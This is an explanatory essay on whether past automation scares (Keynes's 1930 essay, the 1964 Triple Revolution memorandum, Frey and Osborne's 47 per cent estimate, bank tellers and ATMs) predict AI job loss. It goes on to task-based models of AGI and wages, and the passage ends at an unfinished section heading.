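# Do past false alarms about automation show that fears of AI job loss are mistaken?

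## What did the earlier alarms predict, and why did they fail?

Technological unemployment arises when labour-saving methods spread faster than people find new uses for labour. People worried about it long before it had a name. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) recounts how William Lee, who built a knitting machine in 1589, asked Elizabeth I for a patent. She refused, fearing that the machine would make beggars of her subjects. Similar warnings have returned several times in the past hundred years, but mass technological unemployment has not followed.

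Economists disagree about what this record means for artificial intelligence. Timothy Taylor writes on his blog, Conversable Economist, that he brings up the automation scare of the 1960s when he meets people who expect technology to decimate American jobs. He grants that the coming changes could be unlike anything before them, but he is "highly wary" of such claims. Others, including the economists Anton Korinek and Philip Trammell, reply that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task a human can, would be a different kind of case. They disagree about the reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. Whether AGI belongs in the same class as the knitting frame and the mainframe computer depends partly on what people predicted in the earlier alarms, and those predictions differed.

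### Keynes, 1930

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the term "technological unemployment" famous in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay he wrote to counter the pessimism of the early Depression. He thought Britain was suffering from growing pains, with ways of saving labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He called this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

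The rest of the essay uses compound growth to predict the next hundred years. American factory output per head had risen 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925, and Keynes judged that technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 per cent a year even in Europe. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year multiplies seven and a half times in a century. He concluded that living standards in what he called the progressive countries would be four to eight times higher by 2030, which requires growth of roughly 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. His conditions included no important wars and no important increase in population.

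He then asked what people would do with so much productive power. He argued that a rich society can satisfy absolute needs, but that relative needs, which we feel only because we want to stand above our neighbours, may have no limit. Once people had met their absolute needs, he expected them to turn to things other than work and share the remaining work. "Three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" might be enough to keep them content.

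Keynes's income forecast has held up very well. Bibow's *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later* (2024) calculates from real GDP per head that by 2023 the countries Keynes had in mind were already more than four to eight times richer than in 1930, despite a world war.

Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week has done badly. In the United States, average hours fell from 2,440 a year in 1930 to 1,999 in 1964, according to the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). A fifteen-hour week would mean 780 hours a year, so a third of the way through the century Keynes was forecasting, hours had fallen by about a quarter of the amount needed. Bibow finds that hours have kept falling, but more slowly, and that people today work significantly more than Keynes thought likely, Americans more so than Europeans.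 Weekly hours understate the change, because people now take longer holidays and spend more years in education and retirement. Bibow also doubts that Keynes meant the fifteen-hour week as a firm prediction for 2030, because Keynes expected the habit of work to persist "for many ages to come".

Keynes predicted a passing phase of unemployment followed by an abundance of chosen leisure, although writers often cite him as predicting permanent joblessness. Frey and Osborne begin from his "frequently cited prediction of widespread technological unemployment". To the extent that Keynes was wrong, he misjudged what people wanted. They took most of the gains as consumption and only some as free time. His essay also doesn't discuss weak demand for goods, the cause of unemployment that he put at the centre of economics six years later in his *General Theory*. The next alarm, in the 1960s, was largely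 an argument about weak demand.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

The United States was in recession from April 1960 to February 1961, and unemployment rose from 5.0 per cent in June 1959 to 7.1 per cent in May 1961. In the winter of 1960–61, *Time* magazine wrote about "The Automation Jobless" (quoted in Conversable Economist). The alarm continued after the recession, and in 1963 *Life* photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic among the 18 workers it could replace (Akst, 2013, *Automation Anxiety*). On 9 March 1964, President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a national commission on automation (*Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*).

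Two weeks later he received a far more radical memorandum from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a self-appointed group of activists, writers and academics that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner. The committee named three revolutions, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", by which it meant the combination of the computer with the self-regulating machine. Its main concern was cybernation, which it expected to allow almost unlimited output from systems of machines that needed "little cooperation from human beings".

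The committee argued from this premise that the link between jobs and income had become the main thing holding back production. In an industrial economy, it reasoned, most people get their income, and so their right to consume, through a job. Workers displaced by machines would fall back on meagre public support and buy less. Firms would then sell less and shed more workers, even though the machines could produce enough for everyone.

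The committee offered several pieces of evidence:

- Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, above both the historical and the postwar average.
- Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent throughout the decade, with teenagers at about 15 per cent and Black teenagers at about 30 per cent.
- The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was falling. The committee inferred that discouraged people had stopped looking, and put the number who wanted work at over 8 million, twice the official count of the unemployed.
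- Of the 4.3 million jobs that the economy had added between 1957 and 1962, private industry had created only about 200,000 through its own efforts.

As a remedy, the signatories wanted society to guarantee every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right", whether or not they worked. For the transition, most of them also backed public works, cheap housing, 100,000 additional trainee teachers a year, and government licensing to regulate the speed of cybernation.

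The commission Johnson had asked for reported in February 1966. Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson. They accepted that technology displaces particular workers in particular places. The number of farm owners and workers, for example, had fallen from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. But they used arithmetic to argue that technology did not explain high national unemployment.

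Total output equals the number of people at work, times the hours each works, times output per hour. Employment therefore grows at about the rate of output growth, minus productivity growth, plus the rate at which hours fall. The unemployment rate declines only if employment grows faster than the labour force, which gives the condition:

*output growth > productivity growth + labour force growth − yearly fall in hours*

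The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress expected productivity to rise by 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent. Hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 per cent a year. Output would therefore have to grow by about 4.3 per cent a year to keep unemployment where it was, and the American economy had seldom sustained more than 3.5 per cent. The commission took the alarm seriously. It accepted that productivity growth raised the rate at which output had to grow, and it held the government responsible for ensuring that spending kept up.

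The same calculation explains the scare. Output grew by 5.2 per cent a year between 1947 and 1953, but by only 2.4 per cent a year between 1953 and 1960. Over the same period labour force growth rose from about 1 to 1.5 per cent, and unemployment rose. The commission estimated that another 0.4 percentage points of output growth a year would have prevented the rise in unemployment. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 per cent a year, helped from 1964 by a large tax cut, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965.

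The fall in unemployment is strong evidence against the 1964 committee, because it happened while the machines were still in use and during the same rise in productivity that the committee had offered as proof of its thesis. The committee had also argued that machines were surpassing the abilities of less educated workers. If that were true, extra spending should have done little for those workers. But in 1965 the unemployment rate of people with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent, while that of college graduates fell from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent.

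If more spending, by anyone, can put people back to work, then there was work for people to do. A defender of the memorandum would therefore concede the main point by answering that government was supporting employment, though they could cite evidence for it. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had said the same about military and space budgets, which then took up a tenth of national product, and by 1966 the war in Vietnam was adding to demand.

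The committee has a better case on participation. Akst reports that the share of men outside the labour force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 per cent. The median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent after inflation between 1969 and 2009. Early retirement explains some of the rise in men outside the labour force, and foreign trade and the entry of women and immigrants into the workforce also contributed to these trends. Still, many men who lost factory jobs never returned to work, and a low national unemployment rate does not reflect this.

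Two features of the commission's report limit its use as a rebuttal of later fears. First, Congress had asked only about the next ten years. The commission found that no sharp break in technical progress had occurred or was likely within the decade, and its chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that it had "not attempted to deal with the distant future". Second, its members recommended much of the proposed remedy even though they rejected the diagnosis. They proposed that government act as employer of last resort, starting with about 500,000 public service jobs costing about $2 billion, and that Congress study a minimum income allowance, or negative income tax, for families. They wanted the allowance to preserve the incentive to work, an incentive the 1964 committee regarded as obsolete.

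The economist Wassily Leontief, who reviewed the report for The New York Review of Books in December 1966, was not satisfied. He noted that the commission had carefully avoided the words "technological unemployment". He thought managing demand did not address the deeper question of how a society divides its income between workers and owners once machines do more and more tasks better and more cheaply. He pointed to the example of horses, whose work machines had taken over.

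### The 2010s

The next wave also followed a slump. Four years after the official end of the recession of 2007–09, American unemployment was still around 7.5 per cent, and manufacturing had lost 6.3 million jobs between 1990 and 2010. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Race Against the Machine* (2011) that ever faster innovation was making workers redundant, and they developed the theme in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). As Frey and Osborne describe it, their account was new in the kind of work at stake, because computers had moved beyond routine factory and clerical tasks. In 2004 two economists had given a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of a task no programmer could reduce to rules, but in October 2010 Google announced that it had made several Toyota Priuses fully autonomous. Martin Ford, a software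 entrepreneur, argued in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that the memorandum of 1964 had been premature.

The number that people remember from this period is 47 per cent. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, set out to estimate how many American jobs computers could take over, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They took 702 occupations from a US Department of Labor database that describes what each job requires.
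2. With a group of machine learning researchers they labelled 70 of these by hand, giving a 1 if computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all the tasks of the job, provided enough data were available, and a 0 if it could not.
3. They described every occupation by nine variables that stood for things machines did badly: perception and handling of objects (finger dexterity, for example), creative intelligence (originality) and social intelligence (negotiation).
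4. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled jobs and had it give all 702 a probability of computerisation.

Occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 counted as high risk. In 2010 they made up 47 per cent of US employment, compared with 19 per cent for medium-risk occupations and 33 per cent for low-risk ones.

The classifier reproduced the hand labels well, scoring 0.894 on labelled jobs held back from training, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score shows that the labels are consistent with the nine variables, but not that they are correct. According to *More than programming?* (2023), 37 of the 70 hand-labelled jobs were labelled "at risk", so slightly over half the training set was at risk, and the final result was also about half. The match is not automatic, because the classifier sorts jobs by the variables, but the opinions of a group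 of researchers in 2013 clearly had a strong influence on the final figure.

A second weakness is treating each occupation as uniform, when people with the same job title often do different tasks. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn allowed for this in 2016 and found only 9 per cent of US workers at high risk, according to *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021).

Frey and Osborne claimed much less than the headlines did. Their 47 per cent refers to jobs that are "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", not to a predicted unemployment rate. They expressly did not forecast how the mix of occupations would change, and they looked only at machines replacing people in the jobs of 2010, leaving out any work that might appear in the meantime.

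American employment has grown since the study, whose totals imply about 143 million jobs in 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), reports 170.0 million for 2024, nearly a fifth more, although the two counts may not be exactly comparable. The number was about 70 million in 1964, when the Triple Revolution memorandum reached the White House.

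Total employment can grow even as the jobs at risk decline, so it is a weak test. In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, written for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel (2022) examined the occupations themselves and found little evidence of dramatic trends in those considered very vulnerable to AI and robots. His article appeared a few months before the release of ChatGPT. For 2024 to 2034, the bureau projects declines in three groups that Frey and Osborne placed largely or partly at high risk: 3.9 per cent in office and administrative support, 2.0 per cent in sales and 1.1 per cent in production. These declines are consistent with their ranking but far smaller than readers of the headlines would have expected. However, Frey and Osborne regarded such official projections as extensions of normal technical progress that leave out breakthroughs, and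 their loose window of a decade or two runs until about 2033.

"The Future of Employment" (2013) has so far been only partly right about which work machines can do. It put transport and logistics in the first wave of automation and predicted that jobs requiring much creative intelligence were unlikely to be automated in the coming decades. Most American drivers are still human, while language and image models are now used for writing, illustration and programming. The paper did predict that algorithms would eventually program better than people.

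### Wrong about machines, or wrong about the economy

A warning about job loss from automation combines a forecast of what machines will be able to do with a prediction of what will happen to workers if they can do it. Either can be wrong without the other, and the mistake was not in the same part of every past alarm.

Keynes was about right on productivity but wrong about how people would respond to it. Frey and Osborne forecast only what machines would be able to do, and their readers inferred the consequences. The 1964 signatories made claims about both. Their forecast that production would need hardly any people has not come true in the sixty years since. Their account of how the economy worked was also wrong, at least for the economy of their time, because it mistook a shortage of spending for a shortage of work.

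Heilbroner, one of the signatories, also made an argument that did not depend on any particular machine. Even if displaced workers could all become psychiatrists or artists, he wrote, total demand for marketable goods and services must have a ceiling. He mocked the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon for supposing that families early in the twenty-first century would find uses for an average income of $28,000 in 1966 dollars. Simon replied, in the exchange that Akst reprints, that he had "great respect for the ability of human beings" to think of reasonable ways to spend it. Average incomes did not rise as far as Simon projected, but people's wants have shown no sign of reaching a ceiling. Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week had failed for the same reason.

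Another claim from 1964, that machines rather than people would fill new job openings too, has never been tested. Two of the signatories, the economist Robert Theobald and the car worker James Boggs, gave it in a footnote as their reason for refusing to endorse the memorandum's programme of public works and teacher training. If they were right, faster growth in spending would raise output without raising employment. The commission's arithmetic would then offer no solution, because it assumes that extra output needs extra hours of human work. That assumption was safe in 1966. Ford's defence of the memorandum as premature implies that it will not remain safe, but the commission looked only ten years ahead and had no reason to address that possibility.

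## Why did work survive earlier automation, and how far can one generalise?

The commission's assumption that extra output needs extra work from people has held since the first factories. Economists who argue from history can therefore explain why past alarms were wrong, as well as list them. Machines take over some tasks, goods become cheaper, people buy more of them or spend the savings on something else, and firms need workers for whatever the machines cannot do. A run of failed predictions could be luck, but this explanation gives some reason to expect more of the same, provided the process it describes still operates.

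The economy has absorbed very large changes in this way. Farming's share of American employment fell from 60 per cent in 1850 to less than 5 per cent by 1970, and manufacturing's fell from 26 per cent in 1960 to under 10 per cent today, according to *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024). Workers moved into services. Forecasts that ignored this process have proved inaccurate. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's forecast that within thirty years, or by 2025, as little as 2 per cent of the world's labour force would be enough to produce everything people wanted (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, 2015).

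### Three effects of automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the mechanism more exactly. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each of which firms give either to people or to machines. Automation and the changes that accompany it then affect the demand for labour in three ways:

1. Machines take over tasks that people did, so firms need less labour for the same output. This is the displacement effect, and it always lowers the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers.
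2. Production becomes cheaper, so customers can buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines have not taken over. This is the productivity effect.
3. New tasks appear that people do better than machines. This is the reinstatement effect, and it raises the labour share again.

Workers' total earnings equal national output multiplied by the labour share. Suppose output is 100 and the labour share is 60 per cent, so workers earn 60. If new machines cut the labour share to 50 per cent, output must grow by a fifth, to 120, before workers as a group earn 60 again. If new tasks bring the labour share back to 55 per cent, growth of about 9 per cent is enough.

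Unimpressive machines can therefore harm workers more than highly productive ones. A machine only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces displaces that person completely but adds very little to output.

The three effects need not balance in this framework. Using data on American industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo traced the slower growth of employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The forces that had protected workers after the war had therefore weakened before chatbots were used at work.

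The productivity effect also varies between industries, because it depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. In the nineteenth century, power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew, as Bessen (2015) recounts in *Toil and Technology*. For this, the factories' output of cloth had to grow more than fiftyfold. People wanted that much more cloth once it was cheap, but they did not want fifty times as much food, so farm workers had to find jobs in other industries.

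### Bank tellers and cash machines

The best-known modern example is American banking. Cash machines arrived in the 1970s and spread quickly from the mid-1990s. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened 43 per cent more of them in urban areas. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and looking after small businesses. Bessen concluded that the machines had not reduced the number of teller jobs. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010.

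The example is somewhat weaker than it looks, even for those years. In urban areas, the average branch had 65 per cent as many staff as before, and the number of branches rose by 43 per cent. That left total staff at 93 per cent of the original number, so the new branches did not quite make up for the posts lost at each branch. Changes in the law also allowed banks to open more branches, as the economist David Autor has pointed out, so cash machines did not cause all of the growth in branches.

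After 2010 the trend reversed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series that FRED (2026), the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, publishes as *Employed full time* gives these numbers of full-time tellers:

| Year | Full-time tellers |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 274,000 |
| 2007 | 342,000 |
| 2010 | 332,000 |
| 2016 | 235,000 |
| 2019 | 241,000 |
| 2023 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | 183,000 |

That is a fall of 45 per cent in fifteen years. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* uses a different count and puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 teller jobs of all kinds in 2025 and projects a further 13 per cent decline by 2035.

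David Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the decline in teller jobs to the smartphone. He notes that cash machines had reached saturation long before the decline began, and that teller numbers were about the same in 2010 as before the financial crisis. Customers stopped visiting branches, and the number of branches per head has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since its peak in 2009. Cash machines took over some of the tasks in a branch and made the others more valuable, whereas banking apps removed the reason to have the branch. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also cites online banking and branch closures as causes, though it expects better cash machines to reduce staff too.

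Optimists were still telling the first half of the story long after 2010. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, used it in 2017 to explain why he was a "denier" about technological job loss, and Vice President J. D. Vance told The New York Times that there are more tellers today than when the cash machine appeared. Oks calls Vance's claim plainly wrong. Vance may be right on a simple head count, since 339,200 tellers is more than the Ford School's figure for 1970, but the economy now has about twice as many jobs. Oks doesn't expect AI to cause mass job loss soon, because work is full of bottlenecks that require a person. The decline of the teller was hard on tellers but made no visible difference to national employment.

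### Where the new jobs came from

Most of the people who would once have been tellers or farmhands now do other work, often in jobs that had no name in their grandparents' time. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller estimated that about 60 per cent of US employment in 2018 was in occupations that did not exist in 1940. They identified new occupations from the titles added to the lists that the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's answers about their work. The bureau updates these lists every decade, adding a title when a kind of work has become common enough to need one.

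Bank of America used the figure in May 2026 to argue against panic about AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*. The figure is good evidence that reinstatement is large, but it counts job titles, and a new title can describe work that is partly old.

Other findings in the same study are less reassuring, because they show that new work does not necessarily appear where machines replace the old. Until about 1980 new work appeared mainly in production and clerical jobs with middling pay, but since then mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in badly paid services. New job titles also emerged more slowly in occupations where inventions automated the work than in those where inventions made the workers' output more useful.

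Speed also matters. If the old occupations' share of employment fell from 100 to 40 per cent over 78 years, it fell by an average of about 1.2 per cent a year. Nobody knows whether new work could appear several times faster than that.

In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, Acemoglu (2026) predicts that AI will be able to take over less than 5 per cent of work completely in the next ten years. He points out that electricity took decades to change production, and that a speech recognition program reached 95 per cent accuracy in 1997 but brought consumers almost no benefit for the next twenty years. Slow adoption has helped workers in the past because it let many of them retire before their occupation disappeared. But Acemoglu's prediction also depends on his view that AI is still far from reliable enough to automate whole jobs, and past forecasts have both overestimated and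 underestimated what machines would be able to do.

### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Economists see most of these alarms as examples of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work to be done in an economy is fixed. Someone who believes this will conclude that every task a machine takes over leaves one fewer for people, or that making older workers retire will free jobs for the young.

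Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that fears of AI job loss rest on this fallacy. In his account, machines raise productivity, which lowers prices and leaves people with money to spend on other things, and this spending creates new industries and jobs. He adds that workers who use the machines become more productive and so earn more.

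Andreessen then considers the objection that AI might replace all existing human labour. He answers that prices would then fall almost to nothing, demand would soar, and entrepreneurs would hire as many people and use as much AI as they could to meet it. If AI replaced that labour too, he says, the cycle would repeat at a higher level.

The charge is fair against many of the people economists have aimed it at. Rifkin's union leader imagined a fixed total of goods and asked how few workers could make it. Robert Heilbroner's argument in the 1960s that demand has a ceiling was a more careful version of the same idea. Two centuries of rising consumption are strong evidence against both.

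However, one can fear AI job loss without believing that the amount of work is fixed. Even if demand has no limit and new industries keep appearing, each new firm still has to choose between people and machines for its tasks, and it will choose whichever does them more cheaply at the same quality. In Andreessen's answer, entrepreneurs hire both people and AI, but he gives no reason why they would keep hiring people. The lump-of-labour charge does not answer this point, which Theobald and Boggs raised in their 1964 footnote.

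Acemoglu and Restrepo count as new tasks only those in which labour has a comparative advantage, meaning that people give up less of other goods to do them than machines would. New tasks in this sense always raise the demand for labour, but a new product may not create any. Firms needed engineers to build video streaming, but a later product might need no one. Whether growth keeps producing tasks that suit people is a question of fact, and so far it has.

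### What economic historians conclude

Mokyr and colleagues reviewed the debate from the eighteenth century onwards and found no large-scale technological unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. Workers' complaints at the time fit this finding, because they were often about long hours in the mills, which would be an unlikely complaint if work were scarce. Even the Luddites, who broke textile machines between 1811 and 1816, had mixed motives. In Nottingham they were angrier about low wages and working practices than about machinery itself, though the wool-croppers of Yorkshire clearly wanted to stop the machines.

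Some excellent economists had expected worse. David Ricardo at first thought machinery good for everyone, but in 1821 he announced that he had changed his mind. He reasoned that money an employer spends on machines is no longer available to pay workers, so machinery could "render the population redundant", at least for a time. He and his contemporaries largely failed to foresee the new industries, in which the handloom weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators.

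The weavers themselves fared much worse. Factories wiped out their trade quite rapidly after 1815, and the real incomes of most people who worked at home or in small workshops fell while factory wages rose. Mokyr and colleagues write that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect productivity growth. Such losses are compatible with full employment, because young people can enter new trades even if those who lost the old one never recover their income. Tellers face a milder version of the problem today, since only 4 per cent of them move up into better-paid jobs such as loan officer, according to the Burning Glass Institute.

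Historians disagree about why ordinary workers' wages took so long to rise. Robert Allen named the delay "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Allen estimated in 2009 that British output per worker rose by 37 per cent between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. In his account, the new techniques needed a lot of capital, which was scarce, so its owners took most of the gains. They invested their profits, and wages caught up only once capital had become plentiful.

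The Economist has disputed that reading. According to the summary of its coverage in *Should we fear an AI induced jobs apocalypse* (2026), historians now blame much of the hardship on high food prices caused by wars and trade policy, rather than on machines that reduced the demand for labour. Expensive bread helps explain why wages bought so little, particularly before the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. It explains Allen's figures on profits less well, because he found that profits gained at the expense of landowners as well as workers, and landowners ought to do well when grain is expensive. Both causes were probably at work. If The Economist is right, optimists can discount the most frightening precedent they face, but on either account workers suffered from low pay rather than a lack of jobs.

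Joel Mokyr, who won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, was asked whether this time would be different with AI. He told Aventine (2025), in *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI*, that the answer was "basically: No". He said that his grandmother in 1910 could not have imagined a video game designer, and that the jobs of 2100 are equally hard to imagine now. He worries more that ageing populations will leave too few workers. In November 2026 he told *Chicago Booth Review* that investment in AI looked like something of a speculative bubble, but he still wanted technology to move faster and was more worried about political and scientific institutions than about AI.

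His 2015 article was more cautious than that one-word answer. It explained that the Luddites' fears had not come true because early machines could replace only a few human activities. They supplied strength and dexterity, but they could not read, compare, compute or make quick decisions. Future machines might do all of these to some extent, and Mokyr and colleagues called it "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different". They still thought lasting mass unemployment highly unlikely, mainly because comparative advantage should leave most people with useful tasks. They also urged modern economists to be modest, given how wrong Ricardo had been, and that advice applies equally to economists who are sure that new jobs will appear.

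### How much weight the record can bear

Even a generous list of the main alarms has only five entries: the Luddite years, the 1930s, the 1960s, Rifkin's 1990s and the 2010s. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for predicting from a few cases, gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next case will turn out like the previous n. After five false alarms, the chance that the sixth is real is therefore one in seven. If each of the roughly 215 years since the Luddites counts as a separate test, the chance for the next year is less than half a per cent. The rule is of very little help here, because the result depends so much on what one counts. It also assumes that the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones, which is what people disagree about.

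The cases are also not independent. Nearly all the evidence comes from Britain and the United States during one long period of growth, and each generation of machines built on the last. Several of the alarms also began in a slump and faded when spending recovered. These episodes are a good reason to distrust claims that machines are to blame for job losses during a recession, but they tell us little about what would happen if machines could do most of the work, because no machines of those years had that ability.

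The history of bank tellers shows how a long record can mislead. By 2010 American banks had used cash machines for about forty years without any lasting fall in the number of tellers, and an economist could explain why. But the explanation held only while customers needed something in the branch that only a person could provide, and nothing in the data indicated that smartphones would reduce that need. An occupation is much smaller than an economy, though, and tellers who lose their jobs can look for work in other industries, as people in declining trades have always done.

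In each of these episodes, people kept many tasks that machines could not do or could do only at greater cost. The weavers' children could work in telegraphy, the farmhands in factories and offices, and the tellers could advise customers. The productivity and reinstatement effects both work through such tasks. The record is therefore a fairly strong guide to AI that takes over a good deal of work but leaves people plenty that they do better. It contains no example of a machine that could also do the work people moved into.

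## Would AI that can do every task break the pattern?

The reinstatement effect depends on new tasks that people do better than machines. Full automation, in which machines can do all tasks in production, rules out such tasks by definition, because "all tasks" includes those that nobody has invented yet. A firm with a new product could use machines for every step from the first day, however high the demand.

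People might still find work that machines could also do. Most of the debate among economists is therefore about what such work would pay.

### Workers and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief, who criticised the automation commission's report in 1966, repeatedly compared workers to draft horses. In a 1983 chapter, reproduced on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that a worker who loses a job in one industry may not be able to find one in another. He likened the opposite view to claiming that horses displaced from farming and transport could always have been put to some other productive use. Lower wages could delay the replacement of workers, as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the replacement of horses, but only for a time, because tractors kept improving and rations could shrink only so far.

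Until about 1900, fears that machines would replace horses looked as mistaken as fears that they would replace workers. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts that a horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, and that some observers expected canals to make many horses unnecessary. Railways then cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains also created much local haulage to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. By 1960, three million were left, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). Canals and railways had taken over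 only some of the horse's tasks, but the petrol engine eventually took over nearly all of them.

The economist Brad DeLong complained in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) that Joel Mokyr and his co-authors had judged lasting mass unemployment unlikely without considering "peak horse", the point after which demand for horses' labor declined. He argued that anyone in 1900 could have used their reasoning to argue that horses would always find useful work. DeLong thought people had kept finding work because every earlier machine needed a human brain to control it.

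People differ from horses in other ways too. They own property, vote and buy things, and they can revolt. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, pointed out that "human beings are not horses; they can reason" and vote, and he wanted them to vote for shorter hours and income support. Brynjolfsson and McAfee nevertheless wrote later that he had missed important differences of this kind. Votes and property mainly protect people's incomes, since voters can win a pension even if nobody wants their labour. Spending can protect jobs as well, if people choose to buy from one another.

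### When wages rise and when they collapse

One animal's history cannot settle the general case, so economists use models. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the amount of computation a machine needs. In their model, machines can do every task below an automation frontier that rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks are complements, meaning that extra output of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

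Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that do equal work on an automated task. Firms spread capital over the automated tasks and workers over the rest. Labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as each human-only task has less labour than each automated task has capital:

*L / (1 − Φ) < K / Φ*

Automation at first raises wages, because it puts plentiful capital to use and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Eventually those tasks can no longer employ everyone at a wage above what a machine earns. Some people then go back to doing work that machines can also do, and the wage drops to what a machine earns for it.

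This can happen well before full automation. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the inequality fails once machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or 91 per cent. In a simulation with strongly complementary tasks, wages rise until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent, reaching their lowest point while 9 per cent of tasks still need a person. At that point, workers earn the same as they would in the model with no machines.

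Investment pushes wages back up, because more capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. With the values in their simulations, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run. If some tasks are always too complex for machines, wages rise forever as long as the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks more slowly than that, and collapse if it shrinks faster. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save.

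| Scenario | Tasks only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year, never run out | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

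The model has no reinstatement effect because its list of tasks never changes. Korinek and Suh defend this by arguing that new jobs recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. Their argument seems right if AI matches every human ability, and new kinds of jobs would then not protect workers for long. If AI lacks some abilities, much depends on which ones and whether new products require them.

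Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If machines also automate research, technology improves faster, and both wages and returns to capital rise. If production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) reviews many models and finds the same uncertainty about wages. Its conclusions about growth and the labour share are much firmer. Once machines can replace workers throughout production, including in making more machines, a shortage of workers no longer limits output. In the simplest case, output is the sum of what machines make and what people make. Suppose machines make 40 and people 60, and machine output doubles every five years. After 25 years machines make 1,280 and people still make 60. Workers are no poorer,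 but their share of income has fallen from 60 per cent to under 5 per cent.

Wages in this framework can stay flat, as in that example, or they can rise or fall. If robots are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise quickly, much as native workers gain overall from immigrants with different skills. If better robots lead investors to move equipment away from human workers, wages can fall. When a third of the output in the sector that employs people goes to the owners of equipment, wages there fall unless workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as that of robots.

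Expensive robots would only postpone the problem. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine can do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth building.

### Wages set by the price of computing

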